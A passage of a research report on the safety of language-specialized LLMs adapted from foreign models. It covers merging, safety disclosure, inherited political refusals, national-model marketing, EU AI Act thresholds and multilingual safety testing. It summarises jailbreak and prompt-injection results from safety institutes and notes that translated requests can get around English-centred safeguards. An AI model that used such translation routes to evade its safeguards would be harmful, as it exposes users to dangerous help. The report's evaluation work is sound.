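For example, suppose a weight is 0.50 in the parent's base model, 0.56 in its assistant and 0.44 in the adapted base model. Post-training raised it by 0.06, so the merged value is 0.44 + 0.06 = 0.50. The developer repeats this for every weight, which takes very little computation and no training data. The method relies on the two changes still working when combined, which is plausible if both started from the same base model and neither moved the weights too far. The weights must also match one to one. If the developer has extended the vocabulary, the rows for the new tokens have no counterpart in the parent's assistant, so merging adds no post-training to them.

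Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, used a more general formula to build models for Chichewa, which people speak in Malawi, and for Māori. They work at Microsoft's AI for Good Research Lab, and their parent models were from Google's Gemma 3 family:

M = G_base + α · (G_assistant − G_base) + β · (E − G_base)

G_base and G_assistant are Google's two versions, and E is the language expert. The team made E by continuing to pretrain G_base and then fine-tuning it on example conversations. Setting α and β to 1 gives the simple version above, except that E has already had some post-training. For Chichewa, the team set α to 0.4 and β to 0.6. Because these add up to 1, the result is a weighted average of the assistant and the expert. With the weights from the earlier example, this gives 0.4 × 0.56 + 0.6 × 0.44 = 0.488.

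The team chose these values to balance Chichewa against English. Chichewa scores rose with the expert's share up to 0.7, while English scores were best at 0.3. A share of 0.6 gave the best average. Safety played no part in the choice, and a developer who cared more about it might prefer a larger share of the original assistant.

Zamir and colleagues then compared the models on three English tests of social bias and toxic language. The table gives the results for Chichewa, and the Māori results were similar. Higher scores are better on the first two tests and lower scores on the third.

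| Test and model size | Google's assistant | Chichewa expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias), 4B | 59.34 | 48.66 | 54.25 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity), 4B | 81.49 | 42.45 | 77.55 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, 4B | 0.35 | 4.79 | 1.44 |
| BBQ (social bias), 12B | 67.43 | 54.37 | 70.62 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity), 12B | 86.17 | 60.64 | 86.49 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, 12B | 0.21 | 4.26 | 0.85 |

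Merging closed most of the gap, and the larger merged model did slightly better than Google's assistant on two of the tests. On the third, both merged models still scored about four times as high as the originals, though the rates were low. Merging supplied Google's post-training, which the expert had never had because it started from the base model. The expert's poor scores are therefore not evidence that learning Chichewa destroyed its safety training.

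The tests are also far from showing that the merged models are safe for people who write in Chichewa or Māori. All three are in English, and none measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Zamir and colleagues acknowledge that merging "is unlikely to guarantee robust multilingual safety on its own". They point out that later training can reverse safety training, and that people can exploit English-centred protection by translating their requests. They recommend building safety datasets for low-resource languages, partly by translation and partly with the communities that speak them. They also recommend training language-specific guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen for harmful content.

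### What developers disclose

SEA-LION v4.8 combines most of these methods. It is a family of models for Southeast Asian languages from AI Singapore, a national programme, and is broader than a strictly language-specialized model. AI Singapore continued pretraining two Nemotron 3 base models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters. It then trained them with example answers and on-policy distillation at the same time, using a 550-billion-parameter Nemotron assistant as the teacher. Finally, it merged each result with one of Nvidia's finished assistants.

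The table compares what the three teams say about safety.

| Model | Starting point | Safety data described | Safety test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typhoon-S (Thai, 8B) | Base model | None | None | None |
| SEA-LION v4.8 (Southeast Asian languages) | Base models, later merged with assistants | None | Recognising unsafe content in seven languages | Mixed at 30B, better in five languages at 120B |
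| Jupiter-N (Welsh) | Finished assistant | None | AgentHarm | Slightly fewer harmful tasks completed |

None of the three teams describes deliberately teaching its model to refuse harmful requests in the target language. A model may still have learned from safety examples that its developers did not mention, especially if it was trained on a large general dataset or on the outputs of another model that refuses such requests. SCB 10X and Locai Labs published their training data, so outsiders could search it for refusals.

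SEA-LION is the only one of the three with a safety test in the languages it serves. AI Singapore used SEA-SafeguardBench, which checks whether a model can tell acceptable prompts and answers from harmful or culturally inappropriate ones. Scores are adjusted so that 0 corresponds to guessing. The larger model scored higher than its Nvidia counterpart in Tamil (65.55 versus 0), Burmese (10.20 versus 0) and Malay (34.73 versus 21.35). It was less than two points higher in Thai, barely higher in Vietnamese, and lower in Indonesian (49.32 versus 55.19) and Filipino (41.89 versus 45.18). The smaller model still scored 0 in Tamil and Burmese.

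The large gain in Tamil probably comes mostly from understanding the language better. The same model's Tamil comprehension score rose from 17.89 to 80.04, and a model that can't follow a sentence can't judge whether it is harmful. The declines in Indonesian and Filipino are harder to explain, since the model's overall scores in both languages went up. Recognising a harmful request is also a different skill from refusing it, so a model may classify a prompt as unsafe when a tester asks it to and still answer the same prompt from a user.

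Large developers often disclose little about this either. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Of the 24 models whose developers had published a system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers out of a model. The paper's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5 are out of all 24 models (21%) or the 20 multilingual ones (25%). Some developers may have done more than they reported. Still, someone who adapts one of these models often has no account of what safety training it had in the target language.

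Published research does not fill the gap. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 papers from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main society, and discarded the 28% that were not about safety. For 2020, they found 6 safety papers on English alone and 1 that covered any other language. By 2024, the numbers were 118 and 35. Even Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English, and smaller languages appeared mostly in comparisons of many languages. About half of the English-only papers did not mention that they were about English. The survey misses some work because it covers only one group of venues and papers with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, but the imbalance is too large for these omissions to explain.

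Yong and colleagues also argue that developers should report a model's safety in its worst language as well as its average across languages. In Wang and colleagues' 2023 results, for example, ChatGPT was safer than PaLM 2 on average but less safe in its worst language. Reporting both matters even more for an adapted model, because a good average over several languages could hide poor safety in the target language.

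### Political answers

An adapted model can inherit the original model's responses to politically sensitive questions as well as its refusals of harmful requests, because post-training shapes both. Chinese developers must follow their government's content rules, so their assistants may decline to answer questions on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and the status of Taiwan, or may give the official position. This is a particular concern for national models, which developers often build because they want control over what the model says.

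A model adapted from a Chinese base model doesn't directly inherit the post-training of the assistant version, although the pretraining data may also be slanted. It can still learn political answers from a teacher model or from generated examples. Typhoon-S started from a base model, but one Qwen assistant wrote its Thai example answers and another was its teacher. Jupiter-N was adapted from an American model, but its training answers about British culture came from Qwen3-235B. Most of these examples are unrelated to Chinese politics, so the influence may be very small. In distillation, as with refusals, much would depend on whether the training prompts covered the subject.

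Neither team reports testing for this. A useful test would put the same questions to the Chinese assistant, the adapted base model and the finished national model, in Chinese, English and the target language. If the adapted base model answers freely but the finished model repeats the Chinese assistant's position, the likely source is the teacher or the example answers. If all three give similar answers, the slant probably comes from pretraining, and changing the teacher would not remove it. The test should cover several languages because a model may avoid a topic in Chinese but discuss it openly in Thai, or the reverse.

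## How the models are marketed, used and regulated

Developers promote language-specialized models mostly with five claims: that the model handles the language and culture better, needs fewer tokens, keeps data in the country, gives the nation control over its AI, or was built from scratch rather than from a foreign model. The evidence for these claims varies a lot, and much of it comes from the developers. Few developers advertise how well their models refuse harmful requests.

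### India's state programme

Indian officials and companies make most of these claims together. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with an initial budget of 10,372 crore rupees (over $1 billion) for computing infrastructure, applications and language models. The government has since chosen 12 local organizations to build what it calls sovereign models (Indian Express, 2026), and it subsidizes GPU time for startups.

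Three of them launched language models in 2026. Sarvam AI presented Sarvam-30B and Sarvam-105B, named after their parameter counts, at the AI Impact Summit in February. Gnani, a voice AI company in Bengaluru, launched Evon v3.3 in August at the official residence of India's vice-president, who attended. The model has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3.5 billion for each token. In November, Chariot Artificial Intelligence launched Chariot-1, a language model with a companion speech generator.

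| | Sarvam-30B and 105B | Evon v3.3 | Chariot-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed origin | From scratch | From scratch | From scratch, in India |
| Token claim | None reported | About 20% fewer per word than GPT-5's tokenizer | Up to 2.5 times fewer than OpenAI's GPT tokenizer |
| Performance claim | The 30B model beats Gemma 27B, Qwen-30B and others | Beats two unnamed models on an Indian-language test | 5–8% better in Indian languages for the same computation |
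| Safety results | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The Sarvam figures, reported by Financial Express, and the Evon figures come from the companies themselves. The Chariot-1 figures come from a Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology statement reported in IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The ministry helped fund the model, so it isn't an independent source either.

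Gnani advertises guardrails and audit logs for Plexus, its platform for building AI agents. Customers can also run other models on Plexus, so the claim is about the software around a model and doesn't show how Evon itself responds to a harmful request in Tamil.

### Language and cultural knowledge

There is good evidence that extra training can improve a model's knowledge of a language and country. Dicta-LM, for example, gained 24 points on questions about Israel. Launch announcements tend to provide weaker evidence, because the developer picks both the tests and the competitors. Gnani says Evon beat a model of similar size and an Indian model with 105 billion parameters on MILU, a test that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects in 11 languages. Gnani named neither model, so nobody can repeat the comparison. Sarvam named its competitors, which makes its claim easier to check.

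Rakuten, a Japanese online retail group, optimized its Rakuten AI 3.0 model for Japanese. It tested the model on Japanese MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the answers (Rakuten, 2025).

| Model | Japanese MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Rakuten AI 3.0 | 8.88 |
| GPT-4o | 8.67 |
| ABEJA-Qwen2.5-32b-Japanese | 8.04 |
| Llama-3.3-Swallow-70B | 6.51 |

To its credit, Rakuten used a public version of the test from the Institute of Science Tokyo. GPT-4o was both a competitor and the judge, but any bias towards its own style would have hurt Rakuten. More seriously, a lead of 0.21 points on 80 questions is small, and several of the eight question types, such as mathematics and coding, require little knowledge of Japan. For the final release, Rakuten (2026) added tests of Japanese culture and history.

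The December comparison also leaves out DeepSeek V3, the Chinese model from which Rakuten AI 3.0 very probably derives. Without it, a reader can't tell how much of the score came from Rakuten's training, since DeepSeek V3 may already have been strong in Japanese. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei scored 92 models on Japanese and ranked DeepSeek ninth overall and first among open models, according to 聯合新聞網's *日媒：中國開源AI模型崛起 全球市占率15%*, a Taiwanese news report. Any claim that an adapted model has better cultural knowledge should start by comparing it with its parent.

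### Fewer tokens

Gnani says that Evon uses less than half as many tokens per Indian-language word as DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen. This is the easiest claim to check, since anyone with the tokenizers can count the tokens each produces for the same text. A large saving is plausible, because extending Nemotron's vocabulary for eight Indian languages cut its average number of tokens per word by 39%. Indian Express describes the three less efficient tokenizers as "byte-level", but that can't explain why OpenAI's tokenizers do better, since they also start from bytes. A more likely reason is that OpenAI devoted more of its vocabulary to Indian scripts.

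Chariot uses a method called IndicShift, which replaces the separate alphabets of Indian scripts with a shared one. Many of these scripts have matching letters that computers store as unrelated characters, such as the Hindi and Bengali letters for the sound "ka". IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts to 350 letters, so a tokenizer can reuse what it has learned from one script in another.

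A passage that takes 1,000 tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer would take about 800 with Evon's and as few as 400 with Chariot-1's. These figures don't show that Chariot-1 is twice as efficient as Evon, because Chariot-1's figure is a best case and the ministry doesn't specify which OpenAI tokenizer it used. OpenAI's newer tokenizers need far fewer tokens for Indian languages than its older ones.

### Data at home and national control

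Whether data stays in the country depends on where the model runs. Gnani is selling Evon to banks, insurers and government bodies that must follow data residency rules, and it designed the model to run on a single server that the customer controls. Rakuten says it runs Rakuten AI 3.0 in its own isolated cloud and keeps all data internally. A customer can verify such claims fairly easily, but could get the same benefit by running Qwen3 on its own machines.

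Size matters more than specialization when running a model privately. *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, rakuten-junliu's compressed copy of Rakuten AI 3.0, still takes up about 368 gigabytes, and its creator tested it on servers with eight GPUs. The developer also can't watch for misuse or update a filter when a customer runs the model privately, so protection depends on the model's own refusals and whatever the customer adds.

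National control is a vaguer claim. Ganesh Gopalan, Gnani's chief executive, defines sovereign AI as control over one's own data and models, while Sarvam also includes computing infrastructure. David Ha, who runs the Tokyo startup Sakana AI, argues that Japan can't take access to American and Chinese models for granted in security work. Realtid's *Japans drag mot USA och Kina* adds that public bodies often want to inspect the training data, adapt the model and install it locally.

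An open-weight foreign parent model is enough for the last two. Once a government has downloaded the weights, it controls how the model runs, and the original developer can't switch it off. But the government usually can't inspect the training data, so it has much less control over what the model has learned.

Sakana shows how loosely companies can use the language of sovereignty. It says it wants to become Japan's national AI champion, but its Namazu models are adapted from foreign ones. Lautier's *Le Japon lance Sakana Chat, son propre concurrent à ChatGPT* describes versions based on DeepSeek V3.1, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B. *靠中国模型起家，日本AI独角兽谋划上市？* (王, 2026) reports a version based on Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. 王 writes for Guancha, a nationalist Chinese outlet with an obvious interest in this story, but Sakana's own plans support the main point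 that Namazu depends on foreign models. In October 2026 the company announced that it would train a separate family, Sawara, from scratch, with a small version due in spring 2027.

Sakana is not unusual. Nikkei found that six of the top ten models from Japanese companies were based on DeepSeek or Qwen.

### Built from scratch

Of the five claims, the claim that a model was trained from scratch matters most for safety. Such a model isn't built on an earlier one whose refusals it could keep or lose, so its developers are responsible for all of its safety training. The claim is also hard for outsiders to verify.

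The amount of training data gives some indication of whether a model was trained from scratch or adapted from an existing one. Sarvam says it trained its 30-billion-parameter model on 16 trillion tokens, 250 times the 64 billion that the ThaiLLM project used to adapt Qwen3. That amount is normal for pretraining and far more than most adaptations use, but it is the company's own figure. The Soofi S consortium set a better standard by publishing its data sources, hardware and training dates.

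If a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can compare them with those of possible parent models. An adapted model's weights normally stay close to its parent's, while the individual weights of two models trained separately from different random starting points should not closely match. A shared architecture is much weaker evidence that one model was adapted from another. Soofi S, for example, uses Nemotron's architecture but was trained separately.

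A foreign model may influence even a model trained from scratch. LLM-jp, a project at Japan's National Institute of Informatics to build domestic models, uses Qwen to prepare training data, so Qwen's outputs may affect which texts the project's models learn from.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

Rakuten announced Rakuten AI 3.0 on 18 December 2025 as "Japan's largest high-performance AI model". GENIAC, a Japanese government programme that supports AI development, funded part of the training. The company said the model has about 700 billion parameters, with about 40 billion active for each token. It also claimed that the model had cut costs by up to 90% in trials compared with leading models from other companies. Rakuten released the weights under the Apache 2.0 licence on 17 March 2026.

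Rakuten said it had drawn on "the best from the open-source community" but did not name a parent model. It had been more specific about earlier models. In February 2025, for example, Rakuten (2025) described the small Rakuten AI 2.0 mini as "trained from scratch". That phrase does not appear in either announcement of the new model.

People in Japan who tried Rakuten AI 3.0 on release day soon suspected that it was Chinese in origin, according to 世界新聞網's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼 中網民酸：又贏麻了*, a Chinese-language newspaper article relaying a report from Guancha. The model had mentioned China's claim to the disputed Senkaku Islands as well as Japan's. This is weak evidence, since a balanced Japanese model might do the same. Some users then opened the configuration file, which specifies how software should assemble the model, and found a reference to DeepSeek V3.

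The published technical details of Rakuten's model match those of DeepSeek V3. Both models are mixtures of experts, which means most of their layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. Rakuten's announcement rounded the parameter totals, but the model card on the download page (Rakuten, 2026) lists 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active, the same as DeepSeek V3. Both models start with three ordinary layers. Each expert layer after that has 256 experts to choose from, and each token goes through eight of them plus one shared expert. The configuration file for Rakuten's model gives the architecture as "DeepseekV3ForCausalLM", as do two compressed copies, one from rakuten-junliu and one from aixsatoshi (*RakutenAI-3.0-AWQ*).

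This establishes the architecture, and it is a strong inference that the weights also came from DeepSeek. マイナビニュース's *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026) reported that Rakuten had based its model on existing models from the open-source community. Rakuten won its GENIAC funding in July 2025 and presented the model five months later. Pretraining a model of this size from scratch in that time would have been a remarkable achievement, and the company would surely have advertised it. Comparing the two models' public weights could settle the matter.

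The licence dispute began because Rakuten's first upload left out DeepSeek's MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and sell the work if they keep the copyright and permission notice with every copy. After users complained, Rakuten added a NOTICE file containing the line "Copyright (c) 2023 DeepSeek". The Guancha report concluded that Rakuten had broken no law and criticized it mainly for hiding DeepSeek's role in a project that used public money. The legal conclusion seems too generous, because Rakuten would have been in breach of the MIT licence's one condition until it added the missing notice.

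The exact terms depend on which version of DeepSeek V3 Rakuten used. The original V3 had an MIT licence for its code but a separate DeepSeek licence for the model, according to a participant in the Open Source Initiative forum thread *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek then released an improved V3 under the MIT licence, as SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reported. Because the original V3's code and model were licensed separately, the notice might cover only the code, so it doesn't prove where the weights came from.

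Rakuten had not replied publicly when the 世界新聞網 article appeared. In July 2026 its model card still did not name a parent.

Rakuten had handled this differently with RakutenAI-7B, released in March 2024. NVIDIA's *rakutenai-7b-instruct* lists Mistral-7B-v0.1 as the model's parent and says Rakuten extended the vocabulary from 32,000 to 48,000 tokens to handle Japanese more efficiently. Knowing the parent helps a safety tester because Mistral-7B-v0.1 is a base model, so the assistant's refusals must have come almost entirely from Rakuten's own training. The page also lists the datasets used, including two public collections of example answers, Dolly-15K and OpenAssistant1, which a tester could search for refusals.

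### Testing a model without knowing its parent

A tester can measure how often an adapted model refuses harmful requests without knowing its parent model, but the result is hard to interpret. Suppose the adapted model refuses 80% of harmful prompts in Japanese. The adaptation probably helped if the parent refused 60%, but probably did damage if the parent refused 95%, in which case the developer could look for the training data responsible.

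Knowing the parent model also helps testers decide what to test. Researchers may already have published jailbreaks that work on the parent, and many of these are likely to work on its descendants. If someone discovers a new weakness in DeepSeek V3, companies that use Rakuten AI 3.0 should check whether they are affected, but they would not know to do so from Rakuten's description. A tester would also need to know whether Rakuten started from the base version of V3 or the assistant version, because DeepSeek published both.

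Sakana named its model's parent models, which made such a comparison possible. Lautier reports that the DeepSeek parent refused 72% of a set of politically sensitive questions, and that Sakana's post-training reduced this to almost 0% with little effect on mathematics, knowledge and programming scores. Sakana wanted this change, and many users would welcome it, but it also shows that post-training can remove nearly all of one kind of refusal while barely changing scores on ordinary tests. Lautier gives no result for harmful requests, so it is unclear whether the model also became more likely to answer those.

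Rakuten has published little about the model's safety. In the model card, Rakuten warns that the model may produce "biased, inaccurate, or unsafe outputs" and asks users to add safeguards, but gives no test results. The compressed copy from rakuten-junliu was calibrated partly with safety prompts, but it comes with scores only for mathematics and general knowledge.

Rakuten has written more about its services. In its April 2025 *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, it said it classifies AI risks using international standards. Saito and Hirate (2025), in *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について*, told a Japanese government panel that Rakuten reviews AI systems before release and is building guardrails and monitoring to stop them from responding to malicious prompts. This is a reasonable way to protect Rakuten's own customers, but the guardrails and monitoring don't come with the weights,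 so someone who downloads the model gets only the model's own refusals.

### Announcements and actual use

The launches of these models are much better documented than the number of people who use them. Rakuten has given some of the most detailed figures. At a July 2026 press briefing, covered in MarkeZine's *楽天市場「AI-nization」の現在地* (2026), the company said it had AI agents in 11 services, was developing them for 8 more and was considering them for over 50. About half of the 50,000 shops on its marketplace used Rakuten AI for RMS, a tool that helps them run their businesses.

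These numbers don't show how much people use Rakuten AI 3.0, because MarkeZine does not report which model powers the tools, and Rakuten's internal platform offers several. Rakuten also says that shoppers who use its AI assistant spend about 17% more per order than those who search by keyword, but they may already have been planning bigger purchases.

Hugging Face, which hosts the open weights, showed only 81 downloads of Rakuten AI 3.0 in a month, 47 of rakuten-junliu's compressed copy and 1 of aixsatoshi's. Few people have the hardware to run such a large model, and a company could download it once and serve millions of customers, so the counts are a poor measure of the number of users. They do suggest that few outside developers were building on it.

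Other Japanese examples are at an earlier stage:

- Sakana tested its free chatbot, Sakana Chat, with about 1,000 people before opening it to the public.
- Sakana signed a research agreement with the defence ministry in July 2026 to study how AI could analyse information from different sources. 王 reports that the government is also considering its models for the Self-Defence Forces. Neither means that the military already relies on them.
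- SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of the telecoms company SoftBank, opened a free trial of its Japanese Sarashina models in October 2026, as 林 (2026), in *国産AI「Sarashina」が無料で試せるWebサイト、ソフトバンク子会社が公開 6つのAIモデルが呼び出せるAPIも*, reported. Users sign in to this domestic service with a Google account.

The figures for India also mostly cover the supply of models. Gnani lets people download Evon's weights on request, and Sarvam hopes its models will become public infrastructure like Aadhaar, the national identity system. Neither the Financial Express report nor the Indian Express report gives the number of users.

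Usage data is firmer for the multilingual models behind many of these systems. OpenRouter, an American service that gives developers access to many models, and the investment firm a16z estimated that Chinese models had about 15% of the global market in November 2025, up from 1% a year earlier. They measured the text going in and out of models, which is better evidence of use than launches or downloads. But OpenRouter's traffic comes mainly from developers and may not reflect how the public uses AI. The data also excludes anyone who runs a Qwen-based or DeepSeek-based national model on their own servers.

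### Who is responsible under EU law

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, roughly the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, even if that company is based outside the EU. If a developer adapts someone else's model, it has to be clear which of them is the provider of the adapted model.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set thresholds based on training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. As a rule of thumb, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. A company that modifies such a model becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than one third of the computation used to train the original.

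Few language adaptations come close. Training compute in FLOP is roughly 6 times the product of active parameters and training tokens, the same product used to compare Soofi S with Dicta-LM.

ThaiLLM-8B has essentially the same number of parameters as its parent, Qwen3-8B-Base, so the ratio depends only on the tokens:

64 billion ÷ 36 trillion ≈ 0.0018, or 0.18%

The threshold would be 12 trillion tokens, nearly 190 times what ThaiLLM added. Training the parent model took about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the Thai training took about 3 × 10²¹. Even the 1.27 trillion tokens used to adapt Nemotron to Indian languages would be only 3.5% of the total used to train Qwen3.

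If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the guidelines provide a fallback threshold that is much easier to reach. For most models, it is one third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²². The largest Dicta-LM model has 24 billion parameters and was trained on 148 billion tokens, which comes to about 2.1 × 10²² FLOP, or 64% of that threshold, so a somewhat larger project could cross it.

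Below the threshold, the original provider stays responsible for the original model, and the modifier has no provider duties for the adapted model. The modifier may still have duties as the provider of an AI system, for example if it turns the model into a public chatbot. It would then have to make sure people know they are talking to a machine. Stricter rules apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment.

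A company that crosses the threshold could still comply with the Act's model-level rules without checking whether its model refuses harmful requests in the target language. Its duties cover only the modification, and for most models they consist of technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are generally exempt from the first two. The Act requires providers to assess and reduce serious risks only for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times the compute used to train Qwen3-8B.

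Computation is a practical legal test because developers can estimate it in advance, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Sakana eliminated most political refusals with post-training, which usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in pretraining. The test also requires information that developers don't always publish. Rakuten hasn't disclosed the parent model of Rakuten AI 3.0 or the number of tokens it trained on, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio.

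## How safety is measured outside English

Most safety tests in other languages start with harmful requests written in English. A tester translates the requests into the target language, collects the model's answers and often translates those back into English. A second language model, called the judge model, then classifies each answer as safe or unsafe, and the share of unsafe answers is the attack success rate (ASR). Errors can enter at every step, and many of them make a model look safer than it is.

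Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies documented many of these errors in a joint exercise, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Teams from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, in English and nine other languages.

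### From an English prompt to a score

The choice of prompts affects the measured attack success rate (ASR). The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, points out that most multilingual tests are translations of older English ones. English test sets tend to leave out harms specific to other countries, so a model can get a low ASR without being tested on them. If the English prompts leaked into a model's training data, the model may also have learned how to respond to those particular prompts, which would lower its ASR.

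Some prompts make requests that are harmless where the user lives, and counting helpful answers to them as failures would raise the ASR. For example, one copyright prompt in the institutes' test concerned a poem by T. S. Eliot, whose work has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016.

Translation can change the meaning of a prompt. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a milder request to "copy" it, which a model is more likely to fulfill. A scorer may count that response as harmful when working from the English original but not when reading the Malay. A badly garbled translation usually lowers the ASR because the model can't interpret the request.

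The model's answer also varies from run to run, since models normally choose tokens partly at random. This can raise or lower the ASR, and the institutes based their results on a single run per language. They found that some Cantonese answers stopped abruptly, which can lower the ASR because an answer may end before its harmful part.

Translating answers back into English can make nonsense look meaningful. Vij and colleagues print a Telugu answer that annotators found incomprehensible next to an estimated English translation that reads much like an ordinary biography of a film star. If the topic were dangerous, a judge that saw only the English might count such an answer as harmful, which would raise the ASR. A translation can also lower the ASR by dropping a crucial detail. The institutes avoided this problem by having speakers of each language read the original answers.

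Finally, the judge model can score an answer wrongly. The most common reason for disagreement with human annotators was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. The judge often scored such answers as safe, which lowers the measured attack success rate.

### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

A model that doesn't understand a harmful request can't do much to help with it. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 harmful prompts in English and in a language the model handles badly. A developer then adapts the model so that it understands every prompt in that language. Unusable answers are gibberish, off-topic or a repetition of the prompt. The numbers in this example are invented.

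| | English | Target language, before adaptation | Target language, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 85 | 40 | 80 |
| Unusable answers | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Harmful answers | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| ASR | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Harmful share of usable responses | 15% | 20% | 20% |

Before adaptation, the model looks safer in the target language than in English. But it refused only 40 prompts, and half of its answers were useless. The last row leaves those out:

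harmful share = harmful answers ÷ (refusals + harmful answers)

By this measure the model was already less safe in the target language, at 10 ÷ 50, or 20%. Adaptation then doubled the ASR without changing how often the model refused requests it understood. The extra harmful answers are a real problem, but they come from better language skills. A developer who saw only the ASR would probably mistakenly blame weaker refusals. The calculation assumes that the prompts the model misunderstood were no easier or harder to refuse than the rest, which may not be true.

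A tester needs to report the refusal rate and the number of unusable answers as well as the attack success rate (ASR). Answer quality on harmless requests matters too, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero but is useless as an assistant.

The language of the reply also matters. If 30 of the 40 refusals in the example were in English, the test would partly be measuring the model's English behaviour. The result might change if an operator told the model to reply only in the target language, and some users would not understand the English refusals. English replies are common. One of the institutes' models gave 62% of its answers in English on one set of Japanese prompts and more than 75% on the Telugu prompts.

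The institutes also saw models rated as safe when they had failed to understand the question. The Telugu annotator marked many answers harmless because they were unrelated to the question. In French, a model told not to discuss space travel in detail had to decode a question about the first crewed Moon landing. It passed because it wrongly decoded the question as one about the world's largest country.

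### What the safety institutes found

The exercise used 699 English prompts: 251 tested resistance to jailbreaking, 148 covered privacy, and 100 each covered intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Translating them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu produced over 6,000 new prompts, although some languages received only part of the set. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gave a first account of the work in February 2025, so both models are now old. Neither model was specialized in one language.

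Human annotators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model is which. Scores in every language were within about 10 to 15 points of the English score, a much smaller gap than Wang and colleagues found for ChatGPT in Bengali in 2023. But the tests and models differ too much for the comparison to show that the problem has shrunk.

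Models were weakest at resisting jailbreaking, especially outside English, and generally strongest at protecting intellectual property. The jailbreaking prompts used prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions. The Japanese team found that these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other model, they succeeded 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. The Korean team looked at 127 cases in which the English and Korean answers differed in content. The attack worked only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29.

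The set-up probably made these attacks easier in every language. Testers put the model's instructions and the attack in a single message, so the model had fewer cues about which to follow. This could explain why success rates were high overall, but not why they were higher in Japanese and Korean than in English.

English was not always the safest language. On privacy prompts, it scored about 8 points lower on acceptability than the best other language for one model and 14 points lower for the other. Part of this gap may be chance, since the highest of several scores is likely to be partly luck.

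Judge models were least reliable in Japanese, where they disagreed with humans on 18.9% of labels. The disagreement rate was 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean, and at most 5% in the other four languages. Judges can be unreliable even in languages with plenty of digital text, such as Japanese and Mandarin.

The Japanese team published enough detail to show the direction of the errors. The table covers 400 answers from each model to prompts on privacy, crime and intellectual property.

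| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to humans | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, flagged by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Refusals, according to humans | 152 | 224 |
| Of these, recognised by the judge | 67 | 150 |

The judge never flagged an answer that humans accepted, but it missed about half of Model 1's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of Model 2's. It would have rated 10% of Model 1's answers and 3% of Model 2's as unsafe, compared with 20% and 7.5% for humans. It ranked the models correctly, so it might still be useful for comparing two models in Japanese. The annotators could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have swayed them, so the true disagreement could be larger.

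Judges can also mark safe answers as unsafe, as the judge sometimes did in Swahili, where it also counted more answers as refusals than humans did. In Farsi, it missed explicit refusals unless they came at the start, although Farsi refusals often begin with an explanation. No single adjustment can therefore correct for the judge across languages. A 5-point gap in safety between Japanese and Malay would mean little if it were based only on automatic scores.

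Human judgement is also imperfect. The Farsi and Telugu answers each had only one annotator, and the four Korean reviewers often disagreed and sometimes changed their minds. Still, Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, and the rest to the people scoring them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking a judge separately in each language and publishing how much human raters disagree. Both seem like minimum requirements for testing a language-specialized model.

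### Translated prompts and local knowledge

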